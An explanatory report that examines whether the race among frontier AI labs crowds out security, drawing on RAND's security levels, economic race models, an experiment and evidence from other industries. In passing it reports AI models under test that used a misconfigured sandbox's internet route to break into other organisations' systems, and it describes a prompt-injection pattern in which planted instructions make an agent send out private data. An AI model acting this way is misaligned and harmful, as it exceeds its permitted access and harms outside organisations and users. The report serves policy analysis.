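# Does the race to release AI models crowd out security at AI labs, and how could governments evaluate the failures?

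## What is the claim, and what does security mean at an AI lab?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of the day. People in the field usually call them labs. They compete to release better models first. Critics argue that this competition leaves too little money, time and authority for protecting the labs' own models, code, data and computers.

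The argument assumes that AI labs are in a race, in which finishing first brings a large reward and any lab that slows down alone loses out. *Who will put on the brakes first?* (2026), in the Indian newspaper the Financial Express, gives a typical example. If OpenAI spends another six months on safety tests while Anthropic or Google continues at full speed, OpenAI could lose its lead, even though every company may prefer a more cautious industry. Whether the race weakens security is an open question, because a young company that has grown very fast may have poor security even without rivals.

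### What a lab protects, and from whom

A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They fit in a file, and whoever copies it has the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a US cent for roughly 750 words of text. A thief pays only the running cost and can use the model without the lab's restrictions and monitoring.

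Research secrets, the techniques that make the next model better, are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give one away. Labs also hold credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open everything else) and their customers' data. A leaked credential can expose a great deal at once. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

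A test environment, or sandbox, is a computer system that a lab intends to seal off and uses to train or test a model. Test environments belong on the list for a different reason, because the lab has to stop what is inside from getting out.

RAND ranks potential attackers by their resources, from hobbyists through professional criminals to the intelligence services of the most capable states. Insiders, such as disgruntled employees, already have access that outsiders must first gain. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers, a practice known as distillation.

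Since 2026 the labs have also had to treat their own AI agents as a security risk. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running code and using other software. Like an employee, it may hold accounts and work inside the lab's network. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by the end of July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often not put safeguards in place for the models they run internally.

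An outsider can also turn an agent against its owner. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) described three abilities that are dangerous in combination: reading private data, taking in material from untrusted sources, and communicating with the outside world. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted material may get the agent to send out the private data.

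### Where security meets safety

Digital security means protecting a lab's models, code, data, credentials and computers against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Safety, in the sense used here, concerns how the model behaves. Anthropic separates the two in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Security there covers preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, and "alignment" covers ensuring that the models do not cause harm on their own. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice is a safety problem even if nobody has broken into the lab's systems, while the theft of a well-behaved model is a security problem.

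An agent breaking out of a test is both a security failure and an alignment failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its incidents on "a failure of operational security" and two alignment issues, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A configuration error in an outside testing firm's environment left a route to the internet open, and the models used it.

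A critic who blames the race for such incidents therefore needs to specify which fault it caused. Hurry might well explain a badly configured test environment. But why the model then accessed someone else's computers is a research problem that more security staff might not have solved.

### RAND's five security levels

How much security a lab needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND based its 2024 scale on that idea. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including senior staff at frontier companies, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each adding measures to those of the level below.

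| Level | Attackers whom a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

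At SL1, an employee who wants to open a sensitive file logs in with a password and a second proof of identity. At SL5, the lab keeps all copies of the weights, except those serving customers, on a network with no outside connection, in a heavily guarded building where nobody works unsupervised. Even people with permission to enter cannot carry large amounts of data out. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would stop a determined state.

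RAND meant the scale as a guide, not a compliance standard, so a lab's own statement of its level needs careful reading. Google, for instance, described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2". According to RAND, SL2 leaves out insider threats, which are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Later work has built on the scale, which is still in use. Members of the RAND team proposed a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for IFP, an American think tank. In March 2026 a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the labs published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of what SL5 would require. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips. It covers research, software, and the inputs and outputs of models as well as their weights.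 It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft classes misaligned AI models as a distinct form of insider threat, but this first version contains no measures aimed specifically at them.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to research secrets by defining five "insight security levels". The levels are based on compartmentalisation, meaning each employee knows only the part of a secret that their job requires. The two upper levels could involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Such measures slow research, so a lab that adopts them loses speed relative to competitors that don't.

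### How the claim spread

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading American labs "treat security as an afterthought". He argued that a security measure that slowed one lab by 10% might hurt it against its competitors, but that the country would gain if every lab accepted the same delay, because secrets that China has stolen give the US no lead.

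Much of Aschenbrenner's evidence consisted of anecdotes about researchers discussing their work at San Francisco parties and secrets visible through office windows. His strongest evidence came from Google DeepMind, which had published a framework with security levels from 0 to 4 and, by his account, admitted to being at level 0.

Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security so that the United States would win the race. Many of those who repeat the claim in 2026 want the race to slow down. More than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter asking for the option to "buy time", partly to develop security measures (Information Age, *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,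 told the UN Security Council that companies should not take excessive risks just to stay ahead of competitors (Rai, *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*).

By then the claim was common in opinion pages. Wray's (2026) *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* called for a change in the industry's competitive mindset, and a Business Standard column, *The canary in the AI coal mine*, described speed taking priority over safety.

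Many people now make this claim, but that is only weak evidence that it is true. The columnists mostly don't distinguish safety from security, and Business Standard's column is about rivalry between the United States and China, not between companies. The lab chiefs know their own firms, so their admissions deserve more weight, but a rule that slowed every lab equally would also spare their firms the disadvantage of being cautious alone. Amodei also thinks competition can do some good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described a "race to the top", in which recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in it. That is one executive's account of his own firm's influence, but the mechanism is plausible and counts against the critics' claim.

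### Three claims to test

Someone could accept all of this and still not know what would prove it wrong. It helps to split the claim into three, because each needs different evidence:

- Labs spend less on security than they would without rivals.
- Security grows more slowly than exposure does.
- Managers overrule particular security decisions to meet a release date.

The claim about spending is the hardest to test because nobody can observe an OpenAI without competitors, so the evidence has to be indirect. The claim would gain support if labs cut the share of staff or budget that goes to security when a rival pulls ahead, or if an internal document showed executives refusing a security request because of a competitor's launch. Evidence that labs spent more on security as competition sharpened, perhaps because business customers choose suppliers they trust, would count against it. It is hard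 to conclude much from totals alone. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That was a real sacrifice of product work, but it does not show how many engineers the company would have moved without rivals. A successful theft also does not prove that the victim spent too little, since RAND's examples of severe breaches include US intelligence agencies, which had invested heavily in security.

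Exposure means what an attacker, or a misbehaving agent, could take or damage. It grows as models become more valuable, as more people and agents have access to them, and as attackers get better tools. To show that security is falling behind, critics need to compare trends in exposure and in security controls over the same period. Controls that stay the same through several generations of stronger models would support their claim, and so would a growing backlog of known weaknesses. An outside audit that found the necessary controls in place before each new model arrived would count against it.

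The published timetables give some reason for worry. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, mainly with a lab close to automating AI research in mind. They also note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, OpenAI could have those researchers before it can protect them at SL5. Anthropic, in a research post of September 2026, called it "critical that alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance". Wray offers weaker evidence, citing the rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 in Stanford University's AI Index. That count covers AI incidents in general and does not measure how well labs protect themselves.

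Meserole is more optimistic. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He told Congress that established security practices still apply to frontier AI and that AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses first. Even if he is wrong and security is falling behind the models, competition may not be the cause. A monopolist's security could also fall behind if its models improved quickly enough. A government might still want to act on the gap, but the gap alone would not show that competition caused it.

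The claim about overruled decisions is narrower, and an investigator with access to a lab's records could settle individual cases. Companies record risk acceptances, which are decisions to go ahead without fixing a known security weakness. One such record proves nothing, since every company leaves some weaknesses unfixed. A record in which a manager overrode the security team and gave the launch date as the reason would be strong evidence, especially if similar records turned up before other launches. Launches delayed because security staff objected would be evidence against the claim. It would also matter whether those staff had the power to insist. RAND includes a security team with that power only from SL4 upwards.

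Anthropic slowed some training while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, according to Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). So a lab can put security ahead of its schedule, at least after a public failure. Managers face a harder test when nothing has gone wrong yet and a rival is about to release a model. Records that show no overruled security objections would not quite settle how managers decide then, because staff who expect to lose an argument may never put it in writing.

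### Systemic failure and systemic risk

A systemic failure is one whose causes lie in how an organisation or industry works, such as its incentives, staffing and lines of authority. When one manager overrules a decision, the cause may be that manager's bad judgement. If managers at several labs keep doing the same, the cause is probably systemic. Suppose a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The driver made a mistake, but if drivers can keep to the company's timetable only by speeding, and the manager who hears their complaints has no power to change it, sacking the driver leaves the causes of the crash in place.

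The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the similar term "systemic risk" for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could do, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights. A systemic failure, by contrast, concerns why something went wrong inside a company or an industry. Either can occur without the other. For example, a lab can lose its customers' data through a systemic failure even though its model is far too weak to meet the EU's definition. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

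## Why might competing companies spend too little on security?

A company spends too little on security when it declines to spend another dollar that would prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting everyone's losses. This can happen even if nobody is careless. Part of the harm may fall on other people, customers may be unable to tell a secure product from an insecure one, and repairing software after the sale costs little. In some markets, the first company to arrive also takes most of the reward. Only this last reason requires a rival, and a monopolist could underspend for any of the others. The argument that the race causes underspending therefore depends mostly on how much arriving first is worth and how much security slows a lab down.

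### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it. Suppose a security measure costs a lab $3 million. It would spare the lab $2 million in expected losses and spare outsiders another $8 million, perhaps because criminals would otherwise use a stolen model for fraud. The measure is worth $10 million to society, but a lab that considers only its own costs and losses would turn it down, even if it had no competitors.

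Customers can at least complain or leave, but other victims may have no dealings with the lab. In 2026, a model that a lab was testing broke into another organisation's computers. An organisation in that position may never have had a contract with the lab, and so never had a chance to ask for a better test environment.

### Buyers who cannot see security

A customer can try out a model and learn within an hour whether it writes good code, but can't see how many employees can copy the weights or whether a former contractor's password still works. A lab that spends heavily on security therefore struggles to charge more for it, because a rival that spends little can make the same promises.

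Used-car buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so those owners stop selling. AI customers have a similar problem judging security, so labs probably shift spending towards qualities customers can compare, such as ability, price and speed. Competition probably makes this worse, since companies compete hardest on those qualities.

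Large business customers can partly get around the problem by asking for an outside audit or writing security terms into a contract. But a bank that rents a model cares mainly about its own data. It has much less reason to pay to protect the model's weights, because their theft would hurt the lab and perhaps the public without disrupting the bank's service.

### Cheap repairs after the sale

A car maker that discovers a faulty brake has to repair every car, but a software company can write one repair, or patch, and send out copies at almost no cost. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models how this difference affects quality. In the model, a software firm chooses how early to release a product with bugs in it and how much to invest in patching it afterwards. A patch that costs $1 million to write comes to $1 per customer in a market of a million people and 10 cents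 in a market of ten million. A bigger market therefore gives a software firm, unlike a maker of physical goods, more reason to release early with more bugs and fix them later.

In the model, a software monopolist also releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, which is a problem for critics of hasty releases. Customers gain from having a useful product early, even a faulty one, and the monopolist presumably doesn't collect all of that gain.

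A 2003 working-paper version by Arora, Caulkins and Telang added a competitor to the model. The firm with the more valuable product then enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, with a buggier first version, but it also invests more in patching. This supports the idea that competition leads firms to release faulty products earlier, though customers in the model benefit because they get the product sooner and better support afterwards. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that competition affects how quickly firms patch real software.

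Releasing first and fixing later is a reasonable policy for AI labs when flaws are small and show up gradually, but a bad one for one-time losses that can't be reversed. Patching has worked less well than the software industry hoped, and one important reason is that users decide for themselves whether to install the patch (August, Dao and Kim, *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, 2018). A lab that runs a model on its own servers avoids that problem because it can change the model for everyone at once. But no patch brings back a stolen copy of the weights, and repairing a sandbox doesn't undo a break-in that an agent has already committed. A manager who learned the trade on ordinary software could easily apply the same policy to both kinds of failure.

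### A prize for arriving first

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

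Three other quantities matter: the number of teams, n; their enmity, e; and how widely their capabilities vary, μ. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each chooses a safety level of

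s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. At this level, the extra chance of winning from slightly lower safety exactly cancels the extra risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, they both take full precautions.

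Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the chance of disaster in the same two-team race rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows how capable both are. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that rivals may become more careful if they learn they are far apart, or take more risks if they learn they are close together. The paper also found that a race is generally more dangerous the more a small lead improves the chance of winning.

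Safety in these models means precautions against a disaster caused by the AI itself. The reasoning applies to digital security only where security slows a lab down. Isolating research teams from one another clearly does, but measures like cancelling the accounts of people who have left take almost no time, so the race is a weak excuse for neglecting them.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how the prize and the harm to outsiders combine. Two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each can run a security programme that cuts its chance of a serious breach from 20% to 5% but slows the lab down. If both labs run the programme, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one lab skips it, that lab has a 70% chance. A breach costs the lab 40 and outsiders 160.

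When both labs are careful, each expects to win 50 and lose 2 from breaches (5% of 40), which leaves 48. The other results are calculated the same way.

| | Lab B runs the programme | Lab B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A runs the programme** | A gets 48, B gets 48 | A gets 28, B gets 62 |
| **Lab A skips it** | A gets 62, B gets 28 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A does better by skipping security. It gets 62 instead of 48 if Lab B is careful, and 42 instead of 28 if Lab B skips too. The same is true for Lab B, so both skip and each gets 42, when each would have had 48 if both had been careful. Outsiders lose much more from this, since their expected losses are 64 when both labs skip and 16 when both are careful.

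A lab that skips the security programme raises its chance of winning by 20 points, which is worth 20. It also raises its breach risk by 15 points, which adds an expected loss of 6 (15% of the 40 it would lose in a breach). Skipping stops being worthwhile once the lab's own loss from a breach exceeds about 133, since 15% of 133 is 20. A lab that had to bear the whole cost of a breach, 200, would therefore run the programme even in the middle of the race, which is why economists are interested in liability and insurance.

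The choice also changes if skipping the programme raises a lab's chance of winning by only 5 points. That gain is smaller than the loss of 6, so both labs run the programme even though they are still rivals. A race therefore doesn't always produce bad security, but it does when security takes a lot of time and a small delay decides who wins.

Without a rival, Lab A would collect the prize either way and would run the programme to save itself 6, so competition is to blame in this example. Now suppose the programme also cost 10 in money. Even a lab with no rival would then skip it, because it would pay 10 to save itself only 6, although the programme would prevent 30 of harm in total. The outcome would look the same as one caused by a race, even though the lab had no competitor.

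### Gan's model of the race

We can't tell from invented numbers how strong the pressure is. In November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate its strength in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026). His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

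Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. Each also puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Knowledge from safety research builds up and makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower race is usually safer. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If none happens, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and finishing early improves its chances. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% when all three finish together.

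Gan took several starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Labs racing at full speed put half their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan compared this with a rule that makes every lab devote the same share of its computing power to research, with the share set to maximise the labs' joint profit. Under that rule, the labs finish in 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

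The difference comes from what a lab demands before it will accept one more month of delay. Gan measures this as the amount of cumulative danger the month has to remove, and he calls it a hurdle:

hurdle for a racing lab = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits (0.25%), κ is the value of a month's head start in the contest, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's figures, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from waiting for profits, 0.5 from the externality, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The externality arises because each lab ignores the danger it imposes on the other two. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so the contest disappears and the hurdle is only 0.25%.

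The contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. If he removes the contest first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, the contest's share is 69% if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is then 44%, which makes the externality the larger cause.

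Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies voluntarily promised safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab can still choose its speed. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the labs would also race harder, raising the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would cut the risk to about 4%.

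One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone. If a single lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring.

Gan says these figures are illustrative inputs, not estimates of real labs. He also chose the pull of the contest, rather than measuring it, so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. The large share he assigns to the contest partly reflects that assumption. The common rule is extreme because it nearly halts research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the period lasts 30 months and the risk is still 47%.

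Gan's model has two further limits that matter more for security. The danger in it is loss of control over an AI, which destroys every lab at once, whereas a theft or intrusion usually hurts one lab and the people around it while rivals carry on, and some rivals may benefit. Gan also fixes the share that labs devote to safety, so they cannot take money from protection to move faster, as critics accuse real labs of doing. The model therefore gives a reason why labs might hurry, but not why hurrying would lead them to neglect security.

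### Other models of the same race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to that step. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be disastrous. This resembles the critics' claim about spending, though here too the safety spending is meant to prevent catastrophe, not to guard computers.

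They also found that, above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. That would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it. It also gives companies a selfish reason to want common rules, much as both labs in the worked example would gain 6 from a rule that made them both careful.

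In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but whether it makes the outcome more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market. In some markets with few firms, better-funded developers are safer. A government that simply restricted the labs' resources could therefore make the outcome more dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose their speed at each moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a steady rate. Risk begins when the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

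The model's main result is that greater danger can make firms more cautious. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome because the profits from speed outweigh the small chance of losing everything. At high risk, firms that care only about profit can keep pace with the safety threshold, and a permanent race is no longer stable. In between, both outcomes are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing and 0.3448 by racing, measured against its starting profits. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. If the leader expects the rival to hold back too once they are level, it earns more by slowing down.

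In this account, the firms hold back because a disaster would end all their profits. Most breaches cost a company far less, so fear of a breach seems unlikely to slow a lab down unless the breach could threaten its survival.

The models differ on what one cautious lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a lab's value, they would speed up when one lab slowed down slightly. Real labs could behave in any of these ways, depending on the size of the prize, which nobody knows yet.

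Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain at middling levels of risk when firms can hide new models until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an endless race becomes very unlikely if each firm can see at once when the other has stopped and is confident that the other is rational.

This creates some tension with digital security, which depends on secrecy. A lab could probably manage both by publishing how capable its internal models are while guarding how it built them. The conflict is sharper in Gan's model. If every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. There would also be no research secrets left to protect from foreign rivals or anyone else.

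### An experiment with people

Models assume that firms calculate well, but people often don't. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had volunteers play a simple version of the race online. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, who played in 172 pairs.

Each player played a technology company and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Unsafe, they got 2 points each, compared with 1 point each if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest by the end won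 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the game. If they had played Unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If they had played it half the time, the risk was half as high.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
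| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. A player's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict Unsafe choices either. At the 90% level, many of those choices greatly reduced a player's expected score. Over nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, two players who always chose Safe would have earned 59 points each. A player who always chose Unsafe against an opponent who always chose Safe could expect about 12.

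The 10% group did play Unsafe more often, but that comparison is shaky. The experimenters added the group after seeing the first results. About 69% of its players were South African, against 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for players' backgrounds and the course of the game.

The opponent's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe, which fits the idea that corner-cutting spreads from one competitor to the next. However, this finding came from an exploratory analysis. In the analysis the experimenters had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

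The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both sides had played Safe in the previous round, and that result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group who developed the same technology alone. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, so the game left out harm to outsiders. The experiment does show that people in a race will accept a large risk to themselves for a small prize, but a company with a board, lawyers and a security team may behave differently.

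### The incentive to guard the weights

The race also gives labs a reason to invest in security, because a thief who copies a lab's weights can take away its lead. In Gan's contest, if a lab lost a one-year lead over two tied rivals, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 55% to 33%. Losing the lead matters more when the prize is bigger.

The worked example can include the incentive to guard a lead. Suppose a breach lowers a lab's winning chance by 22 points on top of the original loss of 40, so that its own loss is 62. That is still well short of 133, so both labs keep skipping the programme. Even if a breach destroyed the lab's whole prize, a lab that skipped the programme alone would expect 48, compared with 45.5 if both labs ran it. But if skipping gained 9 points of winning chance instead of 20, the lab would skip the programme when its loss from a breach was 40 and run it when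 the loss was 62. So the incentive to guard a lead can matter in a moderately tight race but may be too weak in a very tight one.

It also covers some kinds of security much better than others.

| What goes wrong | Who loses most | Does the race give the lab a reason to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company gets the weights or a research secret | The lab | Yes, a strong one |
| A foreign state or a criminal group gets the weights | Partly the lab, largely the public | Partly, if the thief's use of them costs the lab business |
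| Someone takes customers' data | The customers | Only if they find out and can move to a rival |
| An agent enters another organisation's systems | That organisation | Very little, apart from the bad publicity |

It matters to a lab who steals its model because the lab is protecting its market position. An intelligence service that copies a model for its own use may not take any customers from the lab. This is roughly why Aschenbrenner appealed to the national interest rather than the companies' interests.

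A lab's incentive to protect a model also weakens with time. The model is worth less to the lab once a better one replaces it, but a criminal may find it just as useful as before. Theft can also go unnoticed, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. If managers think they would probably never learn of a theft, they will worry less about it than about meeting a launch date.

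Compartmentalisation protects research secrets but slows the research that those secrets are meant to advance. Even a lab with a strong incentive to keep its methods from rivals may therefore accept some leaks so that its own staff can share their work openly.

If a race rewards only the security that protects a lead, we should expect a lab under pressure to guard its weights more carefully than its test environments. A monopolist would show some of the same pattern, because outsiders bear the harm from an escaped agent however many competitors the lab has. Better evidence that competition contributes to this gap would be that it widens when a rival gets close and narrows when the lab is well ahead.

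## Does competition weaken security in other industries?

Studies of how competition affects security have found different results for hospitals and software companies. American hospitals with more competitors nearby had more data breaches, but software makers repaired flaws faster when a rival's product had the same flaw. Neither industry is much like frontier AI, but the reasons for the difference help to show where competition might weaken a lab's security.

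### Hospitals and patient records

In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) counted about 200 data breaches at US hospitals between January 2006 and August 2011. They compared 380 urban areas, treating each as a separate market.

They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American competition regulators also use. The index squares each hospital's percentage share of the area's beds and adds up the squares, so a higher score means less competition. An area with a single hospital scores 100 × 100, or 10,000. Four equal hospitals, with 25% of the beds each, score 2,500, and five equal hospitals score 2,000.

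Areas that scored 100 points higher on market concentration had 5% fewer breaches on average, after adjusting for population, income, number of beds and how long state law had required hospitals to report breaches. Going from five equal-sized hospitals to four raises the score by 500 points, which was associated with roughly 25% fewer breaches. Less competitive areas also lost fewer records.

The result surprised Gaynor and his co-authors, although they had noted that economic theory could support either outcome. They suggest that hospitals in tight competition spend on things patients can see, and patients can't see how well a hospital protects its files. In line with this, hospitals in more competitive areas were more likely to train junior doctors or have ties to a medical school, which are both expensive and easy to advertise.

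However, the main analysis adds up the breaches in each area without adjusting for the number of hospitals there. If every hospital had a 10% chance of a breach, whatever its size, an area with five hospitals would average 0.5 breaches and an area with four would average 0.4. That is 20% fewer, although no hospital would be protecting its records any better. Larger hospitals did have more breaches, so the real distortion is probably smaller than in this example, but it could still account for a good part of the 25%.

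Gaynor and colleagues also analyzed up to 4,040 hospitals individually, which avoids the problem. All six versions of that analysis gave results in the same direction, but only the result from the version with the fewest adjustments was statistically significant.

Teaching hospitals may also explain part of the result. Kwon and Johnson (2015), in *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, found that the odds of a breach were about twice as high at academic hospitals as at others, after allowing for size and spending. If competitive cities have more teaching hospitals, they will have more breaches too, perhaps because more people handle the records at those hospitals.

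Newer work looks beyond hospitals. Cao, Cheng and Liao (2023), in *The Impact of Competitive Threats from the Product Market on Data Breaches*, studied breaches from 2005 to 2018 and found that firms facing more competitive threats were more likely to have one. This is an early result in a short paper, and they had not yet worked out the mechanism. They also found that firms with a chief information or technology officer were more likely to have a breach. That is probably because such firms hold more data or notice more intrusions, not because the officers cause breaches, and a similar hidden factor could explain the link with competition.

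*Supply Chain Network Security Investment Strategies Based on Nonlinear Budget Constraints* (2025) simulates competing retailers. When a third retailer entered the simulation, the security levels of the first two fell from about 0.95 to between 0.55 and 0.58. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions and doesn't show how real retailers behave.

### Software patches

After someone finds a flaw that attackers could exploit, the number of days the software's maker takes to patch it is a rough measure of effort. The same flaw often affects several companies' products. The 2010 study by Arora and colleagues used this overlap to estimate how much sooner a company patches when others share its problem. It covered a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003.

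In an earlier version of the work, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) estimated that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because customers compare how quickly rival companies respond. Patches came another 24 days sooner because another company with the same flaw might release its patch first, and attackers can study that patch to find the flaw and use it against everyone still unprotected. The 2010 article found that companies in different markets also exerted this second pressure.

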